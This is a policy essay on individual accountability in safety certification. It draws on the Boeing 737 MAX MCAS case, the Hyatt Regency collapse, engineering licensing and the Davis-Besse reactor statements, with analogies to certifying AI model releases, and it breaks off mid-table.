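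The FAA had little capacity to oversee Boeing closely. Its oversight office had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated certification unit had about 1,500 members, then called authorized representatives. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of such units often caught paperwork errors but missed matters that could affect critical systems. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing's unit was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

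The ODA system also changed who chose the signers and whom they talked to. Under the earlier system, individual designees had a regular contact at FAA. Under ODA, Boeing appointed its own representatives with little FAA involvement, and its managers and advisors stood between them and FAA's engineers. This spared FAA many routine questions, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it also made it harder for representatives to raise concerns. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

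### How MCAS grew

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more efficient Airbus model by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design first certified in 1967. The engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. This could bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

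Boeing first designed the 737 MAX's MCAS to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly if triggered again. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. An earlier version on an Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and activated only once at a time, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

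Some Boeing employees had noticed the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated that finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. In December 2015, an engineer serving as an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after a test pilot struggled against repeated MCAS activations, the same engineer asked for a closer look. Colleagues concluded that crews could manage with ordinary techniques and that there was "No real requirement violation".

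These concerns did not reach the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several authorized representatives, whom the industry called the FAA's eyes and ears, knew about the ten-second result but did not report it because no rule specifically required them to. In 2013, one of them had approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. The reason recorded in the minutes was that calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

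### Who knew about the redesign

| Person or office | Role | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Keith Leverkuhn, head of the 737 MAX program | Approved the redesign on March 30, 2016 | Did not know of the ten-second test result |
| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | Approved the redesign | Did not know that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second result |
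| FAA test pilots in Seattle | Took part in certification flights | Knew of the redesign, but their office did not tell other FAA offices |
| FAA's Boeing oversight office | Supervised Boeing's delegated findings | Learned of the redesign after the first crash |
| FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements | Learned of the redesign after the first crash |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 | Asked FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours after the approval | The committee found no evidence that anyone had told him |

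Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee that it had informed FAA of the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system in flight tests. FAA's test pilots did know about the expanded system, which supports part of this account. But Boeing did not update the certification plans, which Teal named as the documents that would have to change, so any office that relied on them had an outdated description of the system.

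The FAA originally kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016, it delegated approval of the first to Boeing's unit. In January 2017, it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017. The FAA and Boeing had produced 88 issue papers on features of the 737 MAX that needed special attention, but none was specifically about MCAS.

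The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610, killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. In the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another false reading triggered MCAS four times, and all 157 people on board died.

### Signed findings and a system nobody answered for

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Its parts appeared in separate plans, which went to separate groups. One representative could truthfully sign that an analysis met the regulation on stabilizer controls while another signed for the flight-control computer, and neither had to consider the combined effect of a bad sensor, a powerful stabilizer and a startled crew. In February 2021, the inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification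 and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS.

Punishing a signer would have been difficult even under strict liability, because an accuser would still have had to show that a statement was false. After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS. Their draft report noted gaps in what Boeing had provided but identified no "noncompliances". If that was right, the individual findings may all have been true. The committee took the absence of noncompliances as evidence against the certification system, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

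Teal came closest to having overall responsibility. He said he was responsible for requirements, design, testing and certification, although no engineers reported directly to him. His approval of MCAS was an internal decision, not a certification to the FAA. If the law had required him to certify that the system was safe, a rule against knowingly false certification would not have covered him, assuming his account to the committee was accurate. Under a negligence rule, the question would have been whether a careful chief engineer, before approving software that can push the nose down, would ask how many sensors control it.

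An AI developer could divide a release statement in the same way. One team leader might certify the cyberattack evaluation, another the biology evaluation and a third the security of the model's files. All three statements could be true even if nobody had considered what the model could do by combining its cyberattack and biology abilities. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require one person to certify the release as a whole and to inquire into everything that certification covers.

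### Pressure from the employer

In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about "undue pressure". More than 520 members of the unit took part. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained the results from a whistleblower:

- 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure.
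- Of those, 80 percent had met it in more than one situation, which is about three in ten of all respondents.
- 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.
- 97 percent understood the process for reporting it.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed the last figure when he testified to Congress. It is less reassuring beside the figure above it, because a reporting process does little good for people who fear using it. Representatives attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, schedules and their dual role as Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives, all of which can create pressure even if no manager threatens anyone.

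Only about a third of the unit responded to the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured perceptions, not how many people signed a finding they doubted. Still, Boeing had reason to take the problem seriously. FAA had found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented Boeing, and in a settlement that took effect in January 2016, it barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company.

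The FAA was also under pressure. In a survey of its staff completed in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the wider safety organization had responded. A designee who wanted to resist a manager could not be sure of the FAA's support.

Employer pressure matters to the choice of knowledge standard. A harsher standard gives signers more reason to refuse when they have doubts, but it does not stop their employer from punishing them for refusing. If the employer's threat is immediate and prosecution is remote, many people will sign.

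### The prosecution of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged over the certification, was Boeing's chief technical pilot. He represented the company in its dealings with the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about manuals and training. He was not a delegated certifier and made no findings on the FAA's behalf. One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of the older 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money.

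On March 30, 2016, a few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Forkner emailed the FAA asking it to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that the system "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That fairly described the old design but not the new one. The FAA agreed to the removal. Leverkuhn and Teal both told the committee that Forkner's team should have heard about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had told them.

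In November 2016 Forkner flew a 737 MAX simulator and messaged a colleague that MCAS was now active at low speed. He added that he had basically lied to the regulators, "unknowingly". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, the training tables that list the differences between the old and new aircraft.

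A federal grand jury in Texas indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud. Each wire fraud count carried up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors argued that Forkner learned the truth in November 2016 and then concealed it from the FAA, so that airlines bought the aircraft without information that mattered to them. They did not need to prove that his March 2016 email was a lie. The judge dismissed the aircraft-parts counts before trial.

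Forkner's lawyers argued to the jury that Boeing's engineers never told him about the expansion. They said the messages described a malfunctioning simulator and portrayed him as a scapegoat for people who knew more. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts after less than two hours of deliberation.

The word "unknowingly" in Forkner's message suggests that he believed what he wrote in his March 2016 email, and so did not act knowingly then. Prosecutors treated the same message as proof that he had found out the truth before he made his January 2017 request. Wire fraud also requires an intent to cheat someone out of money or property, which is harder to prove than a knowing falsehood. The jury gave no reasons, so the acquittal does not establish which element it found unproved.

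Recklessness would also have been hard to prove for the first email, because no evidence showed that Forkner suspected the design had changed. Under a negligence standard, jurors would have had to decide whether a careful technical pilot would have checked the system's current design with the engineers before asking a regulator to delete the system from a manual. That standard might have punished Forkner for a failure that began with the people who did not tell him about the change.

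### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave FAA more control over the signers. Under the Act, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* requires FAA to individually approve each person whom a design company selects for its unit on or after January 1, 2022. Neither FAA nor the company may prohibit a unit member from communicating with FAA staff or seeking their advice. The Act also requires FAA to review and validate assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates a task involving an airliner feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the task is routine. Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within a few seconds is an example of such an assumption.

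Another provision addresses the excuse that no rule required disclosure. A company seeking approval of an airliner must give the FAA details of any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It must also disclose conditions it expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results, and report later changes that would materially alter its submission. These requirements would seem to cover both the redesign of MCAS and the ten-second simulator result.

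The penalties depend on different states of mind.

| Violation | Who is liable | Knowledge standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to disclose or update safety-critical information | The company | Knowing | Civil fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Making a false statement about that information on the company's behalf | The individual | Knowing | Mandatory loss of an airline transport pilot certificate, and a possible civil fine |
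| Harassing, berating or threatening a unit member | A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer | A reasonable person would conclude that the conduct was meant to influence the member improperly | Civil fine |
| Giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the delegated work | A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer | None stated in the definition | Civil fine |

The strictest rules therefore apply to supervisors who interfere rather than to people who make false statements. This is a sensible response to the survey, since a supervisor accused of bullying can always claim to have meant well. But the maximum fine for an individual supervisor is far below the $1 million a company can face. Losing a pilot certificate would be a serious penalty for someone in Forkner's position, but not for an engineer or executive who does not fly.

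For disclosure, Congress required knowledge, the highest standard short of purpose. A company that failed to disclose a danger because its engineers had carelessly missed it would not owe the $1 million fine. Congress set a lower standard in the federal law on transporting hazardous materials. For civil penalties under that law, a person acts "knowingly" if a reasonable person exercising reasonable care would have had the knowledge. This is in effect a negligence standard, and it does not extend to aircraft certification.

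The Act also does not require a named executive to certify that the whole aircraft is safe. The company's duty to disclose gives the FAA more of the relevant facts, but the agency is still responsible for putting them together.

### Boeing after the Act

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The department agreed to defer prosecution for three years, and Boeing accepted more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Forkner was later acquitted, so no individual was convicted of the fraud for which Boeing had admitted responsibility.

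In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to maintain an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor, who had presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the case that November over the objections of many victims' relatives. He criticized the new agreement for failing to secure accountability but concluded he had no power to block it.

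Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but the FAA took back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each newly built aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks.

There is some evidence that the unit's members became better protected. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit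 had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

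## The licensed engineer's seal and the Hyatt Regency collapse

State law can make one engineer responsible for all of the engineering on a building project, whereas no Boeing employee had to certify that the 737 MAX was safe as a whole. The responsible engineer marks the drawings with a seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and license number. Each US state licenses engineers through a board that can suspend or revoke their licenses. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes licensing exams and a model statute for legislatures to adopt.

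### What the seal asserts

An engineer who seals a drawing asserts that it meets professional standards and that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". California's *Professional Engineers Act* (BPELSG, 2025) describes it as independent control and direction of the design, using the engineer's own initiative, skill and judgment. A California regulation adds the practical test of whether the signer can answer questions about the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to take part from conception to completion, and contrasts this with reviewing documents others have already prepared.

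Under the model law, unlicensed staff can do much of the work if a licensed engineer supervises and verifies it and makes the final design decisions. Responsible charge therefore requires the engineer to inquire into the work long before signing it. Under a similar rule, the head of safety in the release example could not certify a cyberattack evaluation that she first saw as a finished score, because she would have had to supervise the testing.

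Sealing work outside one's responsible charge is an offense even if the design is sound. Clients and city officials treat the seal as evidence that a qualified person controlled the work, and they usually cannot repeat the calculations. The model law makes such sealing a separate ground for discipline and does not specify a state of mind for it, whereas an engineer must act knowingly to be disciplined for false certification and at least negligently to be disciplined for poor engineering. Missouri went further and made it a misdemeanor for engineers to seal plans that they had neither prepared nor personally supervised. A board can prove this kind of violation from emails, timesheets and witnesses without deciding whether the design was sound.

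### "Certify" as a professional opinion

Clients sometimes ask an engineer to "certify" a fact, such as the strength of a foundation. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 6735.5* (1986), an engineer who uses that word gives a professional opinion about the facts or findings, not a warranty or guarantee. If the foundation later cracks, an owner who sues has to show that the engineer was careless or dishonest, or broke a separate promise.

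The rule does not excuse careless work. California's *Business and Professions Code section 5536.26*, the equivalent for architects, states that it leaves the ordinary standard of care unchanged. The section on engineers lacks that sentence, but California's board can discipline an engineer for any negligence. Engineers also need a basis for their opinions, as companies do under *Omnicare*. NCEES's *Model Rules* allow engineers to give a public opinion only if they have adequate knowledge of the facts and have competently evaluated the subject.

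California's rule covers facts as well as judgments. If it applied to the head of safety, even her statement that the model attempted all 200 tasks would count as an opinion. That would be generous to her, since the statement can be checked against the logs. An AI law could apply the rule to her statement about acceptable risk and treat the task count as a statement of fact.

Legislators can also prescribe the wording of an engineer's statement. Before anyone can occupy certain private school buildings in California, the engineer must state in writing that, in their "reasonable professional judgment" and to the best of their knowledge, the builder substantially followed the approved plans. NCEES's *Policy Manual* (2025) recommends stronger caveats for an engineer who has to seal drawings of finished construction that they did not supervise. The engineer should list the sources of the information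 and state that its accuracy cannot be guaranteed, so that readers can tell how little the seal covers.

### One rod becomes two

On July 17, 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, when two suspended walkways fell into the crowd. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) describes the design and the engineers' part in it.

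The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. A connection joined each rod to a hollow steel beam in each walkway. If any one of a walkway's connections failed, the others would fail too.

Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, found this design difficult to fabricate and proposed two sets of rods. One set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and the other from that walkway down to the second-floor one.

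The two walkways together weighed 142,000 pounds, or about 71,000 pounds each. Each walkway had six connections. Leaving aside the weight of people, each connection on the upper walkway had to carry:

- **Original design:** 71,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 11,800 pounds. The lower walkway's weight passed directly into the rods.
- **As built:** (71,000 + 71,000) ÷ 6 ≈ 23,700 pounds. The lower walkway now hung from the beams of the upper one.

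The change doubled the load on the upper connections, although the total weight hanging from the roof stayed the same.

The National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that investigated, found that the connection as originally designed had 60 percent of the capacity that the city's building code required, so the design violated the code before anyone proposed a second set of rods. As built, the connection had 31 percent of the required capacity, close to the 30 percent expected from doubling the load on the original design. A third walkway, which hung separately and did not fall, had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building.

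### Who was supposed to check

G.C.E. International had agreed to provide all the structural engineering for the hotel. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, reported to Gillum and did the work.

Structural engineers often let a steel fabricator design connections, and their drawings show when they have done so. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the Hyatt connections. But his drawings made them look finished and left out load figures that Havens would have needed. Havens assumed that G.C.E., Duncan's firm, had designed them.

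G.C.E. had several chances to find the mistake. Havens sent it shop drawings, the detailed plans for making and assembling the steel, and G.C.E.'s procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these. A technician asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. He answered that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Duncan did not review the upper connection or sketch how its parts fitted together. When an architect asked whether the two-rod design was sound, Duncan said it was, but he had not done the necessary calculations.

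During construction, the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and issued a 442-page decision. The board then revoked the licenses of both engineers and the company. The appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988, more than six years after the collapse.

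### Conscious indifference to a duty

Missouri's statute allowed discipline for gross negligence but not ordinary negligence, and did not define either term. Some states treat gross negligence as an extreme degree of carelessness. The commission instead required a state of mind, "a conscious indifference to a professional duty", which it could infer from the engineer's conduct. Duncan and Gillum wanted a definition based on recklessness that required knowing harm was very likely. The Missouri Court of Appeals saw no real difference between the two definitions and compared the commission's version to recklessness in Missouri's criminal law.

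Under the Model Penal Code, however, the accuser must prove that a reckless signer was aware of a substantial risk that the statement was false. Nobody had to prove that Duncan suspected the connection was weak. The court reasoned that a structural engineer has a duty to determine whether a structure is safe. Because the danger of ignoring that duty is obvious to any engineer, the court treated indifference to the duty as indifference to the harm.

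The court also held that the required level of care rises with the danger. An oversight that might be inadvertence in a harmless part of a building can be conscious indifference in a 35-ton walkway above a crowded lobby. Duncan had never designed a similar system, which gave him more reason to check.

This approach would matter for the head of safety who heard of no trouble and never asked her evaluation team whether there was any. Ordinarily she is only negligent. But if the law required her to confirm that every test had run to completion, and she signed knowing that she had not confirmed this, she would be in much the same position as Duncan, even if she sincerely believed the results. A specific duty to inquire can make her state of mind easier to prove, because the accuser can show that she knew she had skipped a required check.

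The commission separately found Duncan guilty of misconduct for assuring the architect that the design was safe. The court agreed that he could be punished for giving that assurance without any basis for knowing whether it was true. The board did not have to show that his failures had caused the deaths. The court held that the engineers were subject to discipline once their defective design was part of the building, whether or not it collapsed, because discipline is meant to protect the public.

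California's statute and the model law make discipline easier by allowing it for any negligence, so a board does not have to infer indifference. Missouri's law on doctors has resembled its law on engineers. According to *Tendai v. Missouri State Board of Registration*, a later case, the medical board could discipline a doctor for gross or repeated negligence but not for a single act of ordinary negligence.

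### Why delegation was no defense

Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for Havens's drawings because he had no authority over the people who prepared them. This objection is serious because it seems unfair to hold people responsible for work they cannot control. Even the rule under which John Park of Acme Markets was convicted excuses an officer who was powerless to prevent a violation. But Gillum had some control over the drawings. Havens submitted its shop drawings to G.C.E. for approval, and Gillum and Duncan could have checked the connection and sent them back. Instead, they approved the drawings without an adequate review.

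Gillum was also responsible under Missouri's statute. An engineer who sealed any document for a project was responsible for the "whole" engineering project, unless the engineer attached a signed and sealed statement disclaiming responsibility for particular documents. Gillum attached no such statement. The duty was non-delegable, so an engineer could give the work to others but remained responsible for it.

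The engineers argued that relying on the fabricator, Havens, was customary in their profession. The court held that a custom cannot override a statute. It also pointed out that employees of steel fabricators did not need a license. If responsibility had moved to Havens along with the work, people the board could not discipline could have made decisions that required engineering expertise.

Gillum therefore answered for Duncan's failures and for his own failure to make sure that someone had reviewed the crucial drawing before he sealed it. The court reversed only the finding that Gillum had committed misconduct over the false report on the atrium. The evidence supported that finding, but the board had never charged him with that misconduct.

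The NCEES model rules are less demanding. They let one engineer coordinate an entire project if the engineer responsible for each technical part seals that part. This resembles Boeing's system, in which each signer vouched for a piece, except that someone accepts responsibility for coordination. Missouri's version exposes gaps better. If the head of safety had to take responsibility for the whole release except the items she listed and disclaimed, a regulator could see from the list what nobody had vouched for.

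### Engineers who need no license

Many American engineers never need a seal because most states have some form of industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees do engineering work on its products without a license. California's statute exempts manufacturers, mining companies, public utilities, research and development companies and other industrial corporations. It covers their consultants and temporary workers as well as permanent staff. The exemption does not cover civil engineering, which includes buildings and bridges.

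Supporters of the exemption usually argue that the company is already liable for harm its products cause, and often has its own regulator. Licensing every engineer who works on a car or a washing machine would be expensive and might add little. Opponents argue that an unlicensed employee has no professional duty that outranks the employer's instructions. NCEES's model rules require licensed engineers to notify their employer, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment and endangers the public. NCEES includes no industrial exemption in its model law, and its policy manual encourages engineers to seek a license even if their state exempts them.

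An accident in Massachusetts tested these arguments. On September 13, 2018, a crew for the utility Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron gas main in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. Sensing lines on the old main still controlled the equipment that regulated the area's gas pressure. When the crew took the old main out of service, its pressure fell, so the equipment sent more and more gas into the pipes that served homes. The explosions and fires killed one person, sent more than 20 to hospitals and damaged 131 buildings.

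The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, blamed weak engineering management. The engineer who planned the work had not arranged for the sensing lines to be moved, and the department that looked after them had not taken part in the company's review of the plan. Massachusetts law exempted utilities, so no licensed engineer had to seal the plan. In November 2018 the agency urged the state to end the exemption for utility work. By the end of the year Massachusetts passed a law that required a licensed engineer to approve gas work that could pose a material risk to the public. In 2019 the agency asked some 30 other states to require licensed engineers to approve and seal plans for gas projects. The 2025 edition of California's statute still exempts utilities, except for civil engineering and nuclear plants.

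It is uncertain whether a seal would have prevented the explosions. A licensed engineer in responsible charge would have had a personal duty to find out what the old main controlled, and could have lost their license for failing to do so. But the engineer who sealed the Hyatt's drawings did not make sure that anyone had checked the connection. The federal recommendation rests on a reasonable inference from one accident. Comparing gas accidents in states with and without the exemption would provide stronger evidence, but serious accidents are so rare that the comparison might take decades.

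### Should AI engineers be licensed?

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring engineers to hold a license to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standardized training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical guidelines. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood. Sharma argues that this would shift power over design from companies to engineers, who would have a professional reason to refuse bad instructions.

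Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review examined 62 models meant to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest scans, and found none fit for clinical use. Researchers had made basic errors in training and testing the models. Sharma reports that developers built, tested and deployed some tools within four weeks.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma answers that these are reasons to create a profession, since its institutions would push engineers to develop standards. Both have a point. A profession can improve its methods over time, but a board that revokes a license needs a standard the engineer could have followed when doing the work.

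*Duncan* shows how much the engineer's seal depends on such standards. Engineers had an accepted way to calculate whether a connection would hold, and Duncan left out necessary calculations. The building code set the required capacity, so investigators could express the failure as a percentage of it. The court concluded that, given the statute and the code, the board did not need expert testimony about acceptable engineering practice. New Jersey's regulations make the dependence on standards explicit, since an engineer who applies a seal accepts responsibility according to the standards of practice in place at the time.

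An AI licensing board would have fewer established standards to apply. It could discipline an engineer for mistakes that competent people already recognize, such as those the reviewers of the COVID-19 tools found, or certifying an evaluation that stopped early and recorded unfinished tasks as failures. But no code specifies how much help with a cyberattack a model may safely give, and developers have no settled methods for measuring many of the risks. If two experts disagreed about whether a release was acceptably safe, the board would have no equivalent of the 60 percent figure to settle the question.

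The disciplinary body is the easiest part to create, since a legislature can establish one by statute. It would still need members who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies that build them. Existing engineering boards have so far focused on engineers who use AI as a tool. In 2025, NCEES adopted a position in its policy manual that these engineers remain responsible for their decisions and must independently check what the AI produces. An engineer who sealed an AI-generated design without checking it could not blame the software, much as Gillum could not blame Havens. The position does not propose licensing the people who build the AI.

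The closest precedent for licensing AI engineers is the licensing exam for software engineers that NCEES introduced in 2013 and withdrew after the April 2019 sitting because only 81 people had taken it. NCEES was able to write an exam, but few people took it, probably because most software engineers could work without a license and so had little to gain. A voluntary license for AI engineers would probably face the same problem.

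A legislature could start by licensing only the people who certify releases, a smaller group than Sharma proposes. Unlicensed colleagues could do most of the work under a licensee's responsible charge, as they do in engineering firms. The licensing board could begin with factual and procedural duties, such as confirming that the tests ran properly, and add standards for judging risk as the field agreed on them.

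In California, where several leading frontier developers are based, a new branch of engineering would not be enough by itself, because the exemption for research and development companies would presumably cover the developers' staff unless the legislature made an exception. It has already made one for nuclear power. Utilities are generally exempt, but the statute requires a licensed engineer in the relevant discipline to approve engineering work on the nuclear plants they own or operate.

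## Deliberate ignorance at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

In 2001, managers and engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor could safely run for a few more months before an inspection. Some of what they told the agency about earlier inspections was false. David Geisen, a manager who had helped prepare the assurances, said he had not known this. A federal jury convicted him after the judge explained that deliberate ignorance, also called willful blindness, could count as knowledge. The NRC's own tribunal, which required actual knowledge, set aside the agency's order banning him from nuclear work.

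### What the NRC asked and what the plant answered

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, called the reactor head, was steel 6.5 inches thick. Control rods passed through it in 69 tubes called nozzles. The reactor's water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes the head's carbon steel if it leaks out. Leaks leave a crust of acid on the metal. Joints above the head had leaked for years, so staff could attribute any crust they found to those joints.

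In 2001 Oconee, a similar plant in South Carolina, found small "popcorn" deposits around its nozzles, along with cracks running around the nozzles themselves. Such a crack could let a nozzle blow out of the head and drain cooling water from the reactor. On August 3, the NRC sent a bulletin asking plants with this type of reactor to describe every inspection of the head in the past four years, including anything that had blocked the view. The NRC wanted high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, to examine every nozzle by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor in April 2002, because an early shutdown would be costly.

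Regulations required the company to answer in writing and under oath. The Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, described the company's letters in *United States v. Geisen*, an opinion the NRC (2010) later attached to a filing in its own case against Geisen. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had led the cleaning of the head in 2000, wrote in his draft of the first answer that staff had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles that year. Another engineer, Prasoon Goyal, doubted this because so much acid had covered the head. Siemaszko changed the figure to a "majority" and then, when a colleague asked what that meant, to 90 percent. In the final letter, dated September 4, the company gave no percentage but assured the NRC that the narrow gap above the head "does not impede visual inspection".

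The NRC was not satisfied, and Geisen, who managed design engineering, took a larger part in the later answers. He had Siemaszko prepare a table of what each inspection had covered. At the trial, a government expert, Melvin Holmberg, went through the inspection videos and counted the nozzles himself.

| Inspection | Nozzles the company reported viewing, out of 69 | Nozzles visible, by Holmberg's count | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
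|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The gap between the first two counts, especially for 2000, is better evidence that the letters were false than the last column is. The last column does not prove it, because the company had claimed only that its staff "viewed" the nozzles.

The 1996 inspection mattered most because the company's safety calculation started from it. The company reasoned that if the nozzles were sound when that inspection ended in May 1996, no crack could be older than that. In the worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe, which meant late 2003, well after the planned refueling. This reasoning required the 1996 inspection to have been nearly complete. Geisen asked Siemaszko to add that year to the table after realizing that the 1998 and 2000 inspections together did not cover the whole head.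 Siemaszko had not seen the head in 1996 and relied on what others told him.

On October 30 the company sent photographs with captions that Geisen had written. He described the pictures as "representative", but they did not show the larger piles of acid. In one caption he wrote that a deposit had been "verified" not to be active or wet. Geisen testified that he based this on a conversation with Siemaszko, who was recalling a conversation with somebody else.

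In December the NRC let the plant run until February 16, 2002. The inspection that followed found five cracked nozzles. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the head, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which was less than 0.4 inches thick. They found the cavity only because one of the nozzles moved.

### The signatures on the green sheets

Before each letter went out, the employees who had written or reviewed it signed a cover document called a green sheet. Geisen signed the sheet for the September letter twice, once for himself and once for his supervisor, Steve Moffitt. Goyal eventually signed too, though he testified that he was uncomfortable doing so because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections and cleaning had been.

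Geisen argued that he was not criminally responsible for the September letter because he had not drafted it and had only signed at the end of the review. He said he reviewed it by reading the passages on plant design to make sure they "sounded right" and checking that the appropriate members of his staff had signed. Goyal's signature was one of those meant to reassure him, but a later signer who trusted the signature sheet would not have known about Goyal's doubts.

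The Sixth Circuit rejected Geisen's argument because he had his own reasons to doubt the letter. In 2000 Siemaszko had put a hold on restarting the reactor until the head was free of deposits. Geisen lifted the hold because workers were going to clean the head first, but they never removed all the deposits. In June 2001 he approved a memorandum acknowledging that deposits had impeded a detailed inspection the year before. Goyal had also sent him several emails about the need for cleaning and better access to the head. A jury could infer from these records that Geisen knew the September letter was misleading when he signed it.

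### Three defendants

The company fired Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002. In January 2006 a grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's response, under section 1001, the federal false-statement law. One count accused them of concealing the condition of the head and the findings of past inspections. Four other counts concerned particular letters, but Cook was not charged in the count about the photographs. Goyal and three other employees avoided prosecution by signing agreements with the government. Geisen refused a similar agreement, which would have required him to admit that he had knowingly and deliberately caused false statements.

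| Defendant | Role in the letters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
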